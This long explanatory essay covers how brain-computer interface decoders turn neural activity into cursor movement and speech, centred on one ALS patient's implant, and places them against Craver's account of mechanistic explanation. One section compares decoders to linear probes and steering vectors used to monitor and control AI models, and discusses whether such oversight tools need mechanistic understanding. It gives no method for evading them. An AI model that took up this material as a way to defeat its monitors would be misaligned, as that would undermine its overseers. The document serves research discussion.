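# Brain-computer interfaces and AI probes: control without mechanistic understanding

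## What is a neural decoder, and what would understanding the brain it reads involve?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer, a robotic limb or a speech synthesiser. The decoder is the algorithm that maps the recorded activity to the movement or word the person intended. Most BCI research serves people whose brains still produce the signals for moving or speaking but whose muscles no longer respond, because of a spinal injury, a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which kills the nerve cells that control the muscles.

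ALS has left Casey Harrell almost completely paralysed, and only practised listeners can follow his speech. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four small arrays of electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the mouth and throat. Now, when he tries to say a sentence, the words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice matched to his voice before the illness can read them aloud. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he produced nearly two million words this way in under two years, mostly with no researcher in the house. The paper calls him "T15"; his name comes from press coverage such as ScienceAlert's *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*.

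Nobody can yet say how the cells under those electrodes produce speech. Some of the scientists who built Harrell's system also worked on a study of how the brain prepares words, and Harrell was one of its two participants. In the resulting preprint, *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can already decode this activity into text, but that the structure of the activity behind sequences of speech sounds "remains unknown".

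### From nerve cell to recorded number

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts lower than outside. During a spike, the voltage inside rises rapidly to about +35 millivolts, then drops below its resting value, and for a moment the cell is harder to excite again. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second.

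A neuron's firing rate varies with what a person is doing, and the way it varies with some quantity is the neuron's tuning. In *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus*, Srinivasan, Wairagkar and colleagues (2026) asked Harrell and a woman who had had a stroke to attempt six words at four levels, from silently mouthed to loud. Of the neurons they could isolate in Harrell's recordings, 65% changed their rate with both the word and the loudness, about 23% with the word only and 8% with the loudness only, and there was no one-to-one match between cells and words.

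All of these neurons lie in the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface whose activity accompanies voluntary movement. Harrell's arrays are in its lower part, the speech motor cortex, but activity there isn't related only to speech. The same arrays picked up imagined hand movements well enough to drive a computer cursor, which, according to *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, nobody had known beforehand. *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles* points out that motor cortex activity also shifts with attention and with unexpected sensations from the body, and for a decoder those shifts are noise. Researchers still disagree about what the region does when it produces a movement. On an older view, its cells represent quantities such as direction, speed or force. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* contrasts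 this with a rival view in which the motor cortex is a pattern generator, where preparation puts it into a starting state and the activity then unfolds by its own dynamics.

The electrodes sample a very small part of this. Each of Harrell's arrays has 64 of them on tines 1.5 millimetres long, which penetrate the cortex and pick up the cells near their tips. (Other implants rest on the brain's surface and record the combined firing of many neurons.) Software samples the voltage 30,000 times a second and logs a spike whenever it drops below −4.5 times its root mean square, a measure of its usual fluctuation. It also measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur. For speech decoding, the system counts the spikes and averages the power in steps of 20 milliseconds, so the decoder receives 512 numbers, two for each of 256 electrodes, fifty times a second. These numbers don't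 identify the type of cell they came from or the cells it connects to, and one electrode's count may include spikes from several neurons.

### How researchers fit a decoder

Researchers build a decoder by collecting examples and adjusting a function until it reproduces them. A sentence appears on the screen, Harrell tries to say it, and the software stores his neural activity with the sentence. Because the researchers chose the sentence, they know what the decoder should output for each recording.

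For a cursor, the simplest decoder is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{v} = Wx + b$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers from the electrodes in the latest time step, *v̂* is the predicted velocity of the cursor, and the weights *W* and the offset *b* are the values that bring the predictions closest to the movements the task called for. Speech needs a more flexible function. Card and colleagues use a neural network that outputs a probability every 80 milliseconds for each of the 39 phonemes (distinct sounds) of American English and for silence. A language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is, then helps pick the most likely sentence. The training method aligns the phonemes with the recording, so nobody has to mark where each one began. The team later also trained the decoder on sentences from Harrell's own conversations that he had confirmed were correct.

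Researchers use some knowledge of the brain to choose where to operate and to decide to decode phonemes, but fitting the decoder requires no account of how the brain produces speech. The result is a fitted readout, which is a function learned from labelled examples that predicts a variable from internal activity without explaining how that activity arises.

A decoder can work even when researchers don't know what produces the signal it reads. In the loudness study, Srinivasan and colleagues could tell from neural activity how loudly a participant had tried to speak, and their classifiers stayed above chance for up to about two seconds after the speech ended. They could not explain this lasting signal, which might come from leftover mouth movement, a sense of recent effort, or differences in posture.

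### Modelling a phenomenon and explaining it

The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that a model can match a system's inputs to its outputs very well and still explain nothing. Ptolemy's epicycles predicted where the planets would appear in the sky, but no one now thinks they are why planets move. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Someone can use Snell's law to calculate how far light bends on entering glass without knowing why it bends. Craver calls models phenomenal if they reproduce a phenomenon without describing the mechanism that produces it.

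Explaining takes mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of the parts of a system, what each does, and how together they produce its behaviour. Craver's main example is the action potential itself. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, work that won them a Nobel Prize. The total current *I* across the cell's membrane is

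$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

where *V* is the voltage relative to rest, *C*<sub>M</sub> is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the remaining terms are the flows of potassium, of sodium and of other ions. Each *G* is a maximum conductance, and *V*<sub>K</sub>, *V*<sub>Na</sub> and *V*<sub>l</sub> are the voltages at which each flow stops. The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* change with voltage and time, and they determine how easily the ions pass.

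One can derive the spike's shape, threshold, speed along the fibre and much else from this equation. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that it was only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". They pictured sodium passing through when three particles had moved into place and a fourth was not blocking it, and *m*³*h* can be read as the probability of that arrangement. But they chose their variables to make the curves easier to fit, and they wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have worked equally well.

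According to Craver, decades of work on the membrane turned the model into part of an explanation. Biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins that form its channels. Others found that a sodium channel opens when a charged segment of the protein rotates, and that a ball on the end of a protein chain can plug it. From these findings, a physiologist can predict that the channel would fail to shut off if someone cut the chain, a change that the 1952 equations can't represent.

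Craver argues on practical grounds that explanation requires more than prediction, and so that Hodgkin and Huxley were not being too modest. He concedes that what scientists call an explanation does not settle the matter, but someone who knows why a relation holds also knows when it will stop holding, and can therefore control the system under a wider range of conditions. His example is an experiment by Daniel Povinelli, in which three of seven chimpanzees learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick while avoiding a trap in the tube's floor. When Povinelli flipped the tube, so that the trap was on top and harmless, the three kept avoiding it, because they had learned a rule that worked without understanding what it depended on.

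By this standard Harrell's decoder is a phenomenal model, and it represents less of the underlying mechanism than the squid equations, whose variables included actual ionic currents. The decoder's weights do not stand for parts of his brain. On day 600 after the operation, the team replaced its neural network with a more accurate one of a very different design, and nobody treated the change as a discovery about speech. Hodgkin and Huxley's remark about equations of a very different form applies here too.

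Understanding comes in degrees, though. Craver describes a continuum from rough sketches of a mechanism, with gaps, to a complete description. The neuroscience of speech is somewhere near the sketches. Krasa and colleagues had two participants prepare nonsense words containing three consonants, and found that activity before the first sound already differed according to the second and third consonants. In one region of one participant's brain, a model that adds up a contribution for each consonant in each position accounted for 57% of the variation in averaged recordings, but only 13% in single attempts. They describe the activity as "encoding" the coming word, but Craver warns that "encode" and "represent" often stand in for a process that nobody has identified yet. The study shows that the information is there before the word begins, and roughly how it is arranged. Researchers have yet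 to find which cells pass it on and how it becomes timed commands to the tongue and lips. This is hard to study because no animal speaks and few people have electrodes in this part of the brain.

### What "control" means

Craver ends by calling the ability to control a system "a mark of understanding". Harrell controls his cursor well even though no one has that kind of understanding of the brain activity his decoder reads. This doesn't contradict Craver, because the system Harrell controls is the cursor, not his brain.

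A user controls a device when it does what the user intends. An overseer controls a system by keeping its behaviour within set limits, noticing when it strays and stopping or changing it, as a chemical plant operator does with gauges and shut-off valves. An experimenter controls a system to learn about it, by changing one part, holding the rest steady and observing the result. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels and abolishes the spike, which is evidence that the channels help produce it. Craver means control in the experimenter's sense, since he describes it as being able to say how a system would behave if someone altered it.

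The user controls a BCI. Harrell sees the words on the screen, corrects them by gaze or cursor, and rates how well the system did. Nobody uses the decoder to constrain Harrell himself, and the device doesn't act on his brain. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) classes current speech implants as one-directional, meaning they don't stimulate the user's brain. Some other implants do. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses to structures deep in the brain to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and some experimental BCIs also stimulate the sensory cortex so that a person feels what a robotic hand is touching.

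### Reading and changing an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a long vector of numbers for that token, called the activation. Activations correspond to the electrode readings in a BCI. Researchers can read every number at every layer, which gives them far better access than they have to the brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with brain scans in which a single data point averages hundreds of thousands of neurons.

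A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a model's activations to detect some property. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed a model statements they have labelled true or false, store the activation *a* for each, and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·a + b* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The simple cursor decoder uses the same arithmetic, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes and neuroscience decoders as one method under two names. Like the decoder, a probe is a fitted readout, so an accurate one does not by itself establish that the model uses the property.

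Researchers use steering vectors to shift a model's behaviour, for instance towards truthful answers, by changing its activations rather than only reading them. They choose a direction *v* in the space of activations, often one found with a probe. While the model runs, they replace the activation *a* with *a + αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. Harrell's implant has no counterpart to steering, whose closest medical analogue is stimulation.

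People who use these tools for AI safety want control in the overseer's sense, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists probes and steering vectors as "monitoring and control tools". How much understanding such control needs has become a practical question in the field. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that specialises in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the working parts of AI models, as Hille and others did for the nerve membrane. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that the team was moving away from complete reverse-engineering towards methods it could test on concrete tasks. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with the simplest methods, including steering and probing. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes",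 which he described as a simple and boring technique that works, as one part of a portfolio of safety measures.

Not all critics of reverse-engineering find simpler tools reassuring. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that full explanation may be out of reach, and that a simplified account that misses rare cases is much less useful for safety, because the risks often arise in those cases. Povinelli's flipped tube is a small example of the same problem.

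Harrell's implant is about the best example there is of a fitted readout that people can rely on every day without an explanation behind it. The success of such decoders would show that probes and steering vectors can make AI systems safe without an explanation, if whatever makes decoders dependable carries over. The decoder reads Harrell's own brain activity, he wants the reading to be right, and he can see at once when it is wrong.

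## How do decoders turn brain activity into movement and speech?

Movement decoders came before speech decoders, and the first ones grew out of recordings from monkeys. In *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) recorded single cells in the motor cortex while the animals moved an arm from one starting point in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Of the 323 cells active in the task, 241 changed their firing rate in an orderly way with the direction of the movement. Each of these fired fastest for one direction, called its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement turned away from it.

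### Cosine tuning

A cosine curve fits this pattern well:

$$r = b + m\cos(\theta - \theta_p)$$

Here *r* is the firing rate, *θ* the direction of the movement and *θ*<sub>p</sub> the preferred direction. The baseline *b* is the average rate over all directions, and the modulation *m* is how far the rate rises above the baseline at the preferred direction. A neuron with a baseline of 20 spikes a second and a modulation of 10 fires at 30 spikes a second for its preferred direction, 20 for movements at right angles to it and 10 for the opposite direction.

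Researchers find the three constants by recording a neuron during movements in known directions. The cosine can be split into *m* cos *θ*<sub>p</sub> cos *θ* + *m* sin *θ*<sub>p</sub> sin *θ*, so the rate is a weighted sum of cos *θ* and sin *θ*, and ordinary linear regression gives the weights. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* obtains each neuron's preferred direction this way, although the paper sides with those who doubt that motor cortex cells represent direction at all.

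Mahan and Georgopoulos (2013), in *Motor directional tuning across brain areas*, report that directional tuning holds for short and long movements, in two dimensions and in three. It also persists after paralysis. Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018), in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, report that neurons still vary their firing rates with the intended movement when people with tetraplegia, who cannot use their arms, attempt to reach. Fitting a movement decoder for them depends on this remaining activity.

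### The population vector

One neuron cannot tell a decoder where the arm is going. If the neuron above prefers 0°, it fires at 27 spikes a second for a movement at 45° and at 27 for a movement at −45°, and its rate also fluctuates from one attempt to the next. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, combined many cells into a single estimate, the population vector. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, the arrow's length depends on how far the neuron's rate is from its baseline, and the sum of the arrows is the decoded direction:

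$$P = \sum_i \frac{r_i - b_i}{m_i}\,u_i$$

The vector *u*<sub>i</sub> has length 1 and points in neuron *i*'s preferred direction. When a neuron fires below its baseline, its arrow points the opposite way. (Versions differ in detail. Some leave out the division by *m*, so that neurons with a larger modulation count for more.)

Suppose someone intends to move a cursor up and to the right, at 45°, and the electrodes record four neurons, each with a baseline of 20 and a modulation of 10.

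| Preferred direction | Firing rate | (r − b)/m | Contribution (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 27 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0 |
| 90° (up) | 27 | 0.7 | 0, 0.7 |
| 180° (left) | 13 | −0.7 | 0.7, 0 |
| 270° (down) | 13 | −0.7 | 0, 0.7 |

The contributions add up to 1.4 to the right and 1.4 upwards, which gives the intended direction of 45°. Two years after the original paper, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988, *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*) applied the same idea to reaching in three dimensions, using 475 cells.

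Now suppose there are three neurons with the same baseline and modulation, two of which prefer 0° and one 90°. For the same intended direction, all three fire at 27, and each has a value of 0.7. The values add up to 1.4 to the right but only 0.7 upwards, which gives an angle of about 27°. The decoded direction is wrong by 18°, even though there was no noise and every neuron followed the cosine formula exactly.

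The algebra shows where the error comes from. For a perfectly tuned neuron, (*r* − *b*)/*m* is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the intended direction *d*, which is the product *u*<sub>i</sub>·*d*. Putting this into the sum gives

$$P = \sum_i u_i\,(u_i \cdot d) = M d, \qquad M = \sum_i u_i u_i^{\mathsf T}$$

With the four neurons, *M* doubles both the horizontal and the vertical part of *d*, which changes the arrow's length but not its direction. With the three neurons, it doubles only the horizontal part. The population vector is therefore correct for every movement only if *M* stretches all directions equally, as it does when the preferred directions are evenly spread. In the three-neuron case, the error is zero for movements at 0° and 90° and largest, at 19.5°, for an intended movement at about 55°.

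Surgeons can't choose the preferred directions of the cells near an electrode, so samples are usually uneven, especially small ones. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports such a bias in a different part of the brain, where the population vector did worst of all the methods tested. Its estimates were skewed towards over-represented directions, and because many visual cells respond to movement both ways along a line, their arrows partly cancelled out.

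The repair is to undo the stretching. *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* describes the standard version, optimal linear estimation, which puts the tuning of all the neurons into a matrix *B* and solves for the velocity by regression:

$$\hat{v} = (B^{\mathsf T}B)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T} r$$

In the three-neuron example, this means halving the horizontal total, which gives 0.7 both horizontally and vertically, or 45° again. The two methods agree when the preferred directions are evenly spread. Both are weighted sums of firing rates, like the simple cursor decoder *v̂* = *Wx* + *b*, but they get their weights from different sources.

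Engineers kept using the population vector anyway. *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* used it because it makes changes in a neuron's tuning easy to see, and cited an earlier comparison in which most users compensated for a poor spread of preferred directions during use.

That is only possible in closed loop, where the user sees the decoder's output and can correct it as it happens. In open loop, researchers run the decoder on recorded activity without showing the user its output. The difference became important once researchers used decoders for control. *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz, 2002) compared the two conditions in a task where subjects reached for targets in a three-dimensional virtual space, using a population vector from about 18 cells. Schaeffer and Aksenova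 note that neural activity also differs between the two conditions. A decoder fitted in open loop often gets worse when a user takes control of it, and decoders fitted on closed-loop data do better.

### The Kalman filter

The population vector decoder estimates direction separately at each time step, using only the few spikes each neuron fires in that step. A neuron firing at 27 spikes a second produces an average of 1.35 spikes in 50 milliseconds, and one firing at 13 produces 0.65. Counts this small give a poor estimate of a neuron's firing rate, so the decoded direction jitters. Counting spikes over a longer window reduces the jitter but makes the cursor slower to respond.

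The Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use for tracking aircraft, adds the knowledge that a hand or a cursor doesn't jump about at random. It consists of two equations:

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$x_t = C s_t + \eta_t$$

The decoder has to estimate the state *s*<sub>t</sub>, usually the position and velocity of the cursor. The first equation describes how the state carries over from one time step to the next, and the second describes how the electrode readings *x*<sub>t</sub> depend on it. *ε*<sub>t</sub> and *η*<sub>t</sub> are random errors, whose typical size researchers estimate from the training data along with *A* and *C*.

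Li, Li and Li (2016), in *An Improved Unscented Kalman Filter Based Decoder for Cortical Brain-Machine Interfaces*, give the second equation for the common position-velocity version. Each unit's firing rate, minus its mean, is a weighted sum of horizontal and vertical position and velocity. The two velocity terms together are the cosine curve again, multiplied by the speed of the movement. So the filter contains an encoding model, which predicts firing from movement, and decoding uses that model in reverse to estimate movement from firing.

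It does so in two moves. First it predicts the new state from the old estimate. Then it compares the readings it would expect in that state with the actual readings, and shifts the estimate by a fraction of the difference:

$$\hat{s}_t = A\hat{s}_{t-1} + K\,(x_t - CA\hat{s}_{t-1})$$

The gain *K* depends on how noisy the readings are compared with the movement. Suppose the last estimate of the cursor's speed was 10 centimetres a second, the first equation predicts no change, and the new spike counts alone suggest 16. If the gain gives the new evidence a weight of one quarter, the estimate becomes 11.5. If the 16 was a fluke, the cursor's speed has changed only a little. If the user did speed up and the counts keep suggesting 16, the next estimates are 12.6, 13.5 and 14.1. With steps of 50 milliseconds, the estimate makes about two thirds of the change in a fifth of a second. A smaller gain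 makes the cursor steadier but increases its lag.

Li and colleagues tested a richer encoding model on two monkeys with 96 electrodes each, adding the hand's acceleration, the target's position and the recent spikes of all the other units. On recorded movements, the ordinary position-velocity filter reconstructed the path of the hand with an average correlation of 0.812, and the enriched version reached 0.851. Both models were much worse at predicting the activity of the neurons. The correlation between a unit's predicted and actual firing was 0.098 for the ordinary filter and 0.210 for the enriched one. Decoding still works because the errors of many units partly average out, and because the first equation rules out most of the wild movements that a bad reading would suggest.

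Accounting for recent spikes improved the prediction of firing the most, while acceleration and target position improved the reconstructed movement the most, so a better description of the neurons did not necessarily make a better decoder. Some of the additions had nothing to do with the brain. A decoded velocity is almost never exactly zero, which makes it hard to hold a cursor still, so the team kept the cursor in place unless a statistical test indicated that the user wanted to move. They also drove the cursor with the movement predicted for 100 milliseconds ahead. With all the changes, monkeys controlling the cursor through their implants took an average of 1.56 seconds per target, down from 2.05 with the group's earlier decoder.

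### The recurrent network

With its terms rearranged, the Kalman update becomes

$$\hat{s}_t = (I - KC)A\,\hat{s}_{t-1} + K x_t$$

so each new estimate is a weighted sum of the last estimate and the new readings. A recurrent neural network has the same outline with the constraints removed. It carries a list of numbers *h*<sub>t</sub> from one step to the next, updates it with a non-linear function of the old list and the new readings, and computes the output from it:

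$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \hat{v}_t = W h_t + b$$

The Kalman filter carries a position and a velocity from one time step to the next, and its matrix *C* describes how neurons are assumed to be tuned. The numbers in the network's *h*<sub>t</sub> have no assigned meaning, and no part of the network is a tuning curve. Training adjusts all the weights together until the output is right.

Card and colleagues gave Harrell such a network for his cursor 654 days after the operation. The network is small, with two layers of 64 units. Every 10 milliseconds it takes in one measure of signal power from each of the 256 electrodes and outputs a horizontal and a vertical velocity. The team trained it on up to 44 earlier sessions in which he had steered the cursor to targets. They assumed that he meant to move straight towards the target at each moment, and to hold still while the cursor was touching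 it. Training penalised any velocity at right angles to the target's direction and rewarded velocity towards the target, up to a limit.

Until then he had used a linear decoder that was refitted every day. With it, he needed 2.0 minutes on average before he could control the cursor, and almost 17 minutes of calibration over the day. With the network, whose weights stayed fixed from day to day, these times fell to 0.8 and 9.2 minutes. He still did the calibration task because the system needed fresh averages for each electrode and a separate click decoder had to be refitted. The comparison isn't controlled. The linear decoder's record covers about ten months, while the network's covers less than four weeks, after all that practice.

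Researchers measure a cursor's performance in bits per second, which rises with both speed and the number of targets to choose between. In formal tests, Harrell reached 2.90 with the neural cursor. A correct choice among the 196 tiles of a 14-by-14 grid is worth about 7.6 bits, so he made roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker and the same grid, he reached 0.80. With larger tiles, the eye tracker did better, at 2.59 compared with 1.67 for the cursor, which is why he mostly uses his eyes for the large buttons of the BCI's own screen and the neural cursor for his computer. The researchers had told him to imagine moving a mouse with his right hand, but he said that after a while he stopped thinking about movement and relied on "intuition".

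Other groups have decoded intended movements and used them to move the patient's own body. Mavrych and colleagues describe a "digital bridge" that decodes signals from the motor cortex of a man with long-standing tetraplegia and stimulates his spinal cord below the injury, allowing him to stand, walk and climb stairs. In another case, a system used electrodes on the brain's surface to detect a paralysed person's intention to grasp, with 89.0% average accuracy, and then stimulated the hand muscles. Most results of this kind come from one person or a few, and Mavrych and colleagues advise treating them as proof of concept. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025), a review of literature up to December 2024, identified only 80 people worldwide who had received an implant for paralysis or loss of speech.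 About 70% of the 112 studies reviewed reported decoder accuracy, and 18% reported whether the patient improved on any clinical measure.

### From neural features to words

People with implants used to write by steering a cursor over an on-screen keyboard or by clicking through letters. In 2021 Willett and colleagues decoded attempted handwriting into text, and the fastest systems since then have decoded attempted speech. Mavrych and colleagues describe two from 2023, one that produced 62 words a minute with 23.8% of them wrong and another that produced 78 with 25% wrong. Dohle and colleagues put smartphone typing at 36 words a minute and natural conversation at 160. In 2024 the group treating Harrell reported 97.5% word accuracy.

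The first stage of Harrell's decoder prepares the neural features, the 512 numbers from his electrodes. The software rescales each number using its average and spread over the last 5 to 20 things he said, because an electrode's usual level shifts from hour to hour. It then smooths the numbers over time.

In the second stage, the neural network outputs phoneme probabilities every 80 milliseconds, or roughly 13 times per word at his average speed of about one word per second. The possible outputs are the phonemes, silence and a "blank", which means that nothing new has begun and lets the training align the phonemes with the recording automatically. A program then merges repeats and drops blanks. For the word "cat", the run *k, k, blank, a, a, blank, t* becomes *k, a, t*, as do many other runs. Training raises the combined probability of all the runs that reduce to the right phonemes, which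 the researchers look up in a pronouncing dictionary.

The third stage finds the words. The program looks for the sentence *w* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\log P(\text{neural activity} \mid w) + \alpha \log P(w)$$

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the phoneme probabilities, the second measures how plausible it is as English, and *α* sets how much weight plausibility gets. Suppose Harrell tries to say "close the door", and the neural evidence slightly favours "tore" over "door", since *t* and *d* differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. The program still picks "door", because it follows "close the" far more often in ordinary English. There are too many possible sentences to check them all, so the program keeps a short list of the best beginnings and extends each one, word by word, from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he has finished, a large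 language model re-ranks the candidates.

The words appear about a fifth of a second after he attempts them. The final version appears a median of 1.8 seconds after he stops, and the language models take 1.6 of those seconds.

### How much does the language model add?

*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the performance of a Mandarin decoder with and without a language model. The participant was a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy who could speak normally. She had 256 electrodes on the surface of her brain for 13 days so that her doctors could find the source of her seizures. Over 11 days, she read single characters aloud while the team recorded her brain activity.

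Mandarin is hard to decode because most characters are one syllable of one to four phonemes, and the pitch contour, or tone, changes the meaning. If a decoder gets one phoneme wrong, the result is usually another real syllable, so a language model can't detect the error. Qian and colleagues therefore used one network to decode whole syllables and another to decode the tone. On held-out recordings, the first picked the right one of 394 syllables 71.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing, and the second picked the right one of four tones 69.1% of the time. Accuracy rose from 20.4% with 5 training repetitions of each syllable to 55.6% with 20.

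Even a decoder that identified every syllable and tone correctly would need a language model to choose the right character, because more than 20 Chinese characters can share one syllable and tone. Qian and colleagues used a 3-gram model, which scores each character by the two before it. In live sentence decoding, the system got 61.5% of the characters right from the neural signals alone and 73.1% with the language model, while the speed fell from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute.

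That gain of nearly 12 points comes from a very small test, in which the participant read five fixed sentences six times each. The two percentages match 16 and 19 correct out of 26 characters, so the improvement may be three characters a run. The researchers' 99% confidence intervals, 50.0 to 73.1 and 61.5 to 80.8, overlap widely. The language model also had an unusual advantage because, according to the paper's methods, its training text consisted of the sentences used in the experiment. On the day of the test, the system also found the start of each syllable from the sound of her voice, which a paralysed user could not provide. The team later built a detector that works from neural signals. The results show that a language model can correct characters that the neural decoder gets wrong, but they are weak evidence of how many it would correct in open conversation.

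Results in English give indirect evidence that much of a speech decoder's accuracy depends on how far the options are narrowed by something other than brain activity. The 2023 system that decoded 62 words a minute had a word error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, using the same electrodes in the same person.

A language model also makes the remaining errors harder to spot. Harrell allowed the researchers to publish the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated "mostly correct", but readers can't tell from the sentence which words are wrong.

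### Two years at home

Harrell is the first person known to have used a speech BCI of this kind on his own at home for a long period. Card and colleagues followed him for 22 months. His four arrays lie in the left precentral gyrus, the ridge that holds the motor cortex, in area 55b, area 4, and the upper and lower parts of area 6v. The array in upper 6v responds little to speech but provides most of the signal for the cursor. Wires through his skin connect the arrays to four networked computers on a cart, which he can use around the house but not take out of it.

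For the first nine months, a researcher had to be there to connect him, and he used the system for about 3.7 hours on the days he had it. On day 281, after a change to the terms of the trial, his carers began connecting him, and his use rose to 9.5 hours a day. Setup takes about 20 minutes, and the system can then run for up to 19 hours without their help. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days, more than 3,800 hours in all. He talked with family and friends, sent emails, joined video calls and kept a full-time job.

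In that time he produced 183,060 sentences, not counting those he said in a privacy mode that stores nothing. He averaged 56 words a minute, up from six to seven before the implant, when he spoke through a trained listener or typed with a head-controlled mouse.

The signals were fairly stable, but they changed enough that a decoder needed updating to keep working. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes after 19 months. Card and colleagues also compared how strongly each electrode responded to speech on different days, using a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical patterns. For the three arrays that responded to speech, the similarity stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart.

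So the software recalibrates in the background while he talks. Once he has said five or six sentences on a new day, it creates a correction for that day, a list of numbers added to the network's input. It sets aside a third of his new sentences as a test set, refits the network on the rest mixed with sentences from three earlier days, and keeps the new version only if it does better on the test set. In the mornings he can also read up to 20 prompted sentences.

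The decoder learns only from the sentences in Harrell's conversations that he has confirmed. It learns nothing from sentences it got wrong and he left uncorrected, though these might have been the most informative.

### Over 99% of words, 53% of sentences

In tests where Harrell tried to say a sentence shown on the screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. At home, 53.3% of his sentences were completely correct at first decoding. He repaired another 12.9%, rated 26.1% mostly correct, and rated the remaining 7.7% incorrect. The 92% given in the paper's summary as the share he labelled at least mostly correct includes the sentences he repaired.

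Part of the gap arises because a sentence counts as correct only if every word is, and his sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If word errors were independent, 99.2% word accuracy would make about 0.992<sup>10.7</sup>, or 92%, of such sentences perfect. Most of the gap remains unexplained, since getting 53.3% would require a word accuracy of about 94%. These estimates are rough because errors tend to cluster and his sentences varied a great deal in length.

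The way he speaks accounts for much of the rest. The best scores come from tests in which he voiced the words, at about 31 words a minute. Over time he went over to moving his face without making a sound, because it tired him less, and he became much faster. In prompted tests of this silent speech he reached 49.7 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. By the same arithmetic, that would make 68% of 10.7-word sentences perfect. Card and colleagues suggest that neurons change their rates differently in the two ways of speaking. (Silent speech still involves trying to move the mouth. Speech that a person only imagines is a different problem.)

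The two numbers also come from different decoders. The 99.2% figure is for the network that the team installed on day 600. The home record runs from early in the study to day 678, so an older, less accurate network decoded most of its sentences. His results improved in the later months.

The rest comes from the conditions of ordinary conversation. Accuracy varied with his tiredness, his speed, the topic and the length of his utterances. He often ran several sentences together, and the chance of a flawless result falls with every word, though the longest utterance decoded perfectly had 215 words. A prompted test lasts 50 to 200 sentences, while at home he might talk all day. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in his conversations was not consistently as high as in the prompted sessions.

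The two numbers also differ in who checked them. In a prompted test, a program counts the errors against the sentence on the screen, but at home only Harrell knows what he meant to say. The team asked him to be strict and to reject a sentence with "cats" for "cat". He had a reason to be honest, because he knew his ratings would train the decoder. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than one sentence in a hundred, but Card and colleagues had no independent way to check.

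## How much did decoder engineers need to know about motor cortex?

The population vector and the Kalman filter both rest on the assumption that neurons in the motor cortex fire according to the direction or velocity of a movement. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether they do. Meanwhile, decoders became faster and more accurate, and philosophers have since argued about what that means for understanding the brain.

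### Three accounts of the motor cortex

Georgopoulos's recordings suggested that the motor cortex specifies where the hand should go, and that circuits further down, such as those in the spinal cord, determine which muscles contract. If that is right, a direction decoder recovers the quantity that the cells signal.

Emanuel Todorov offered a rival account in *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements* (2000). He argued that the motor cortex drives the muscles fairly directly, and that its neurons seem to encode the movement of the hand only because of the way muscles work. A muscle pulls less strongly the faster it shortens, and less strongly once it is already short. To get a force *F* out of it, the cortex therefore has to send a drive of roughly

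$$u = F + bv + kp$$

where *v* is the hand's velocity in the muscle's pulling direction, *p* is how far the hand has already moved that way, and *b* and *k* are constants. In a quick reach the velocity term is large, so the activity rises and falls with the velocity of the hand even if the cells send nothing but muscle commands.

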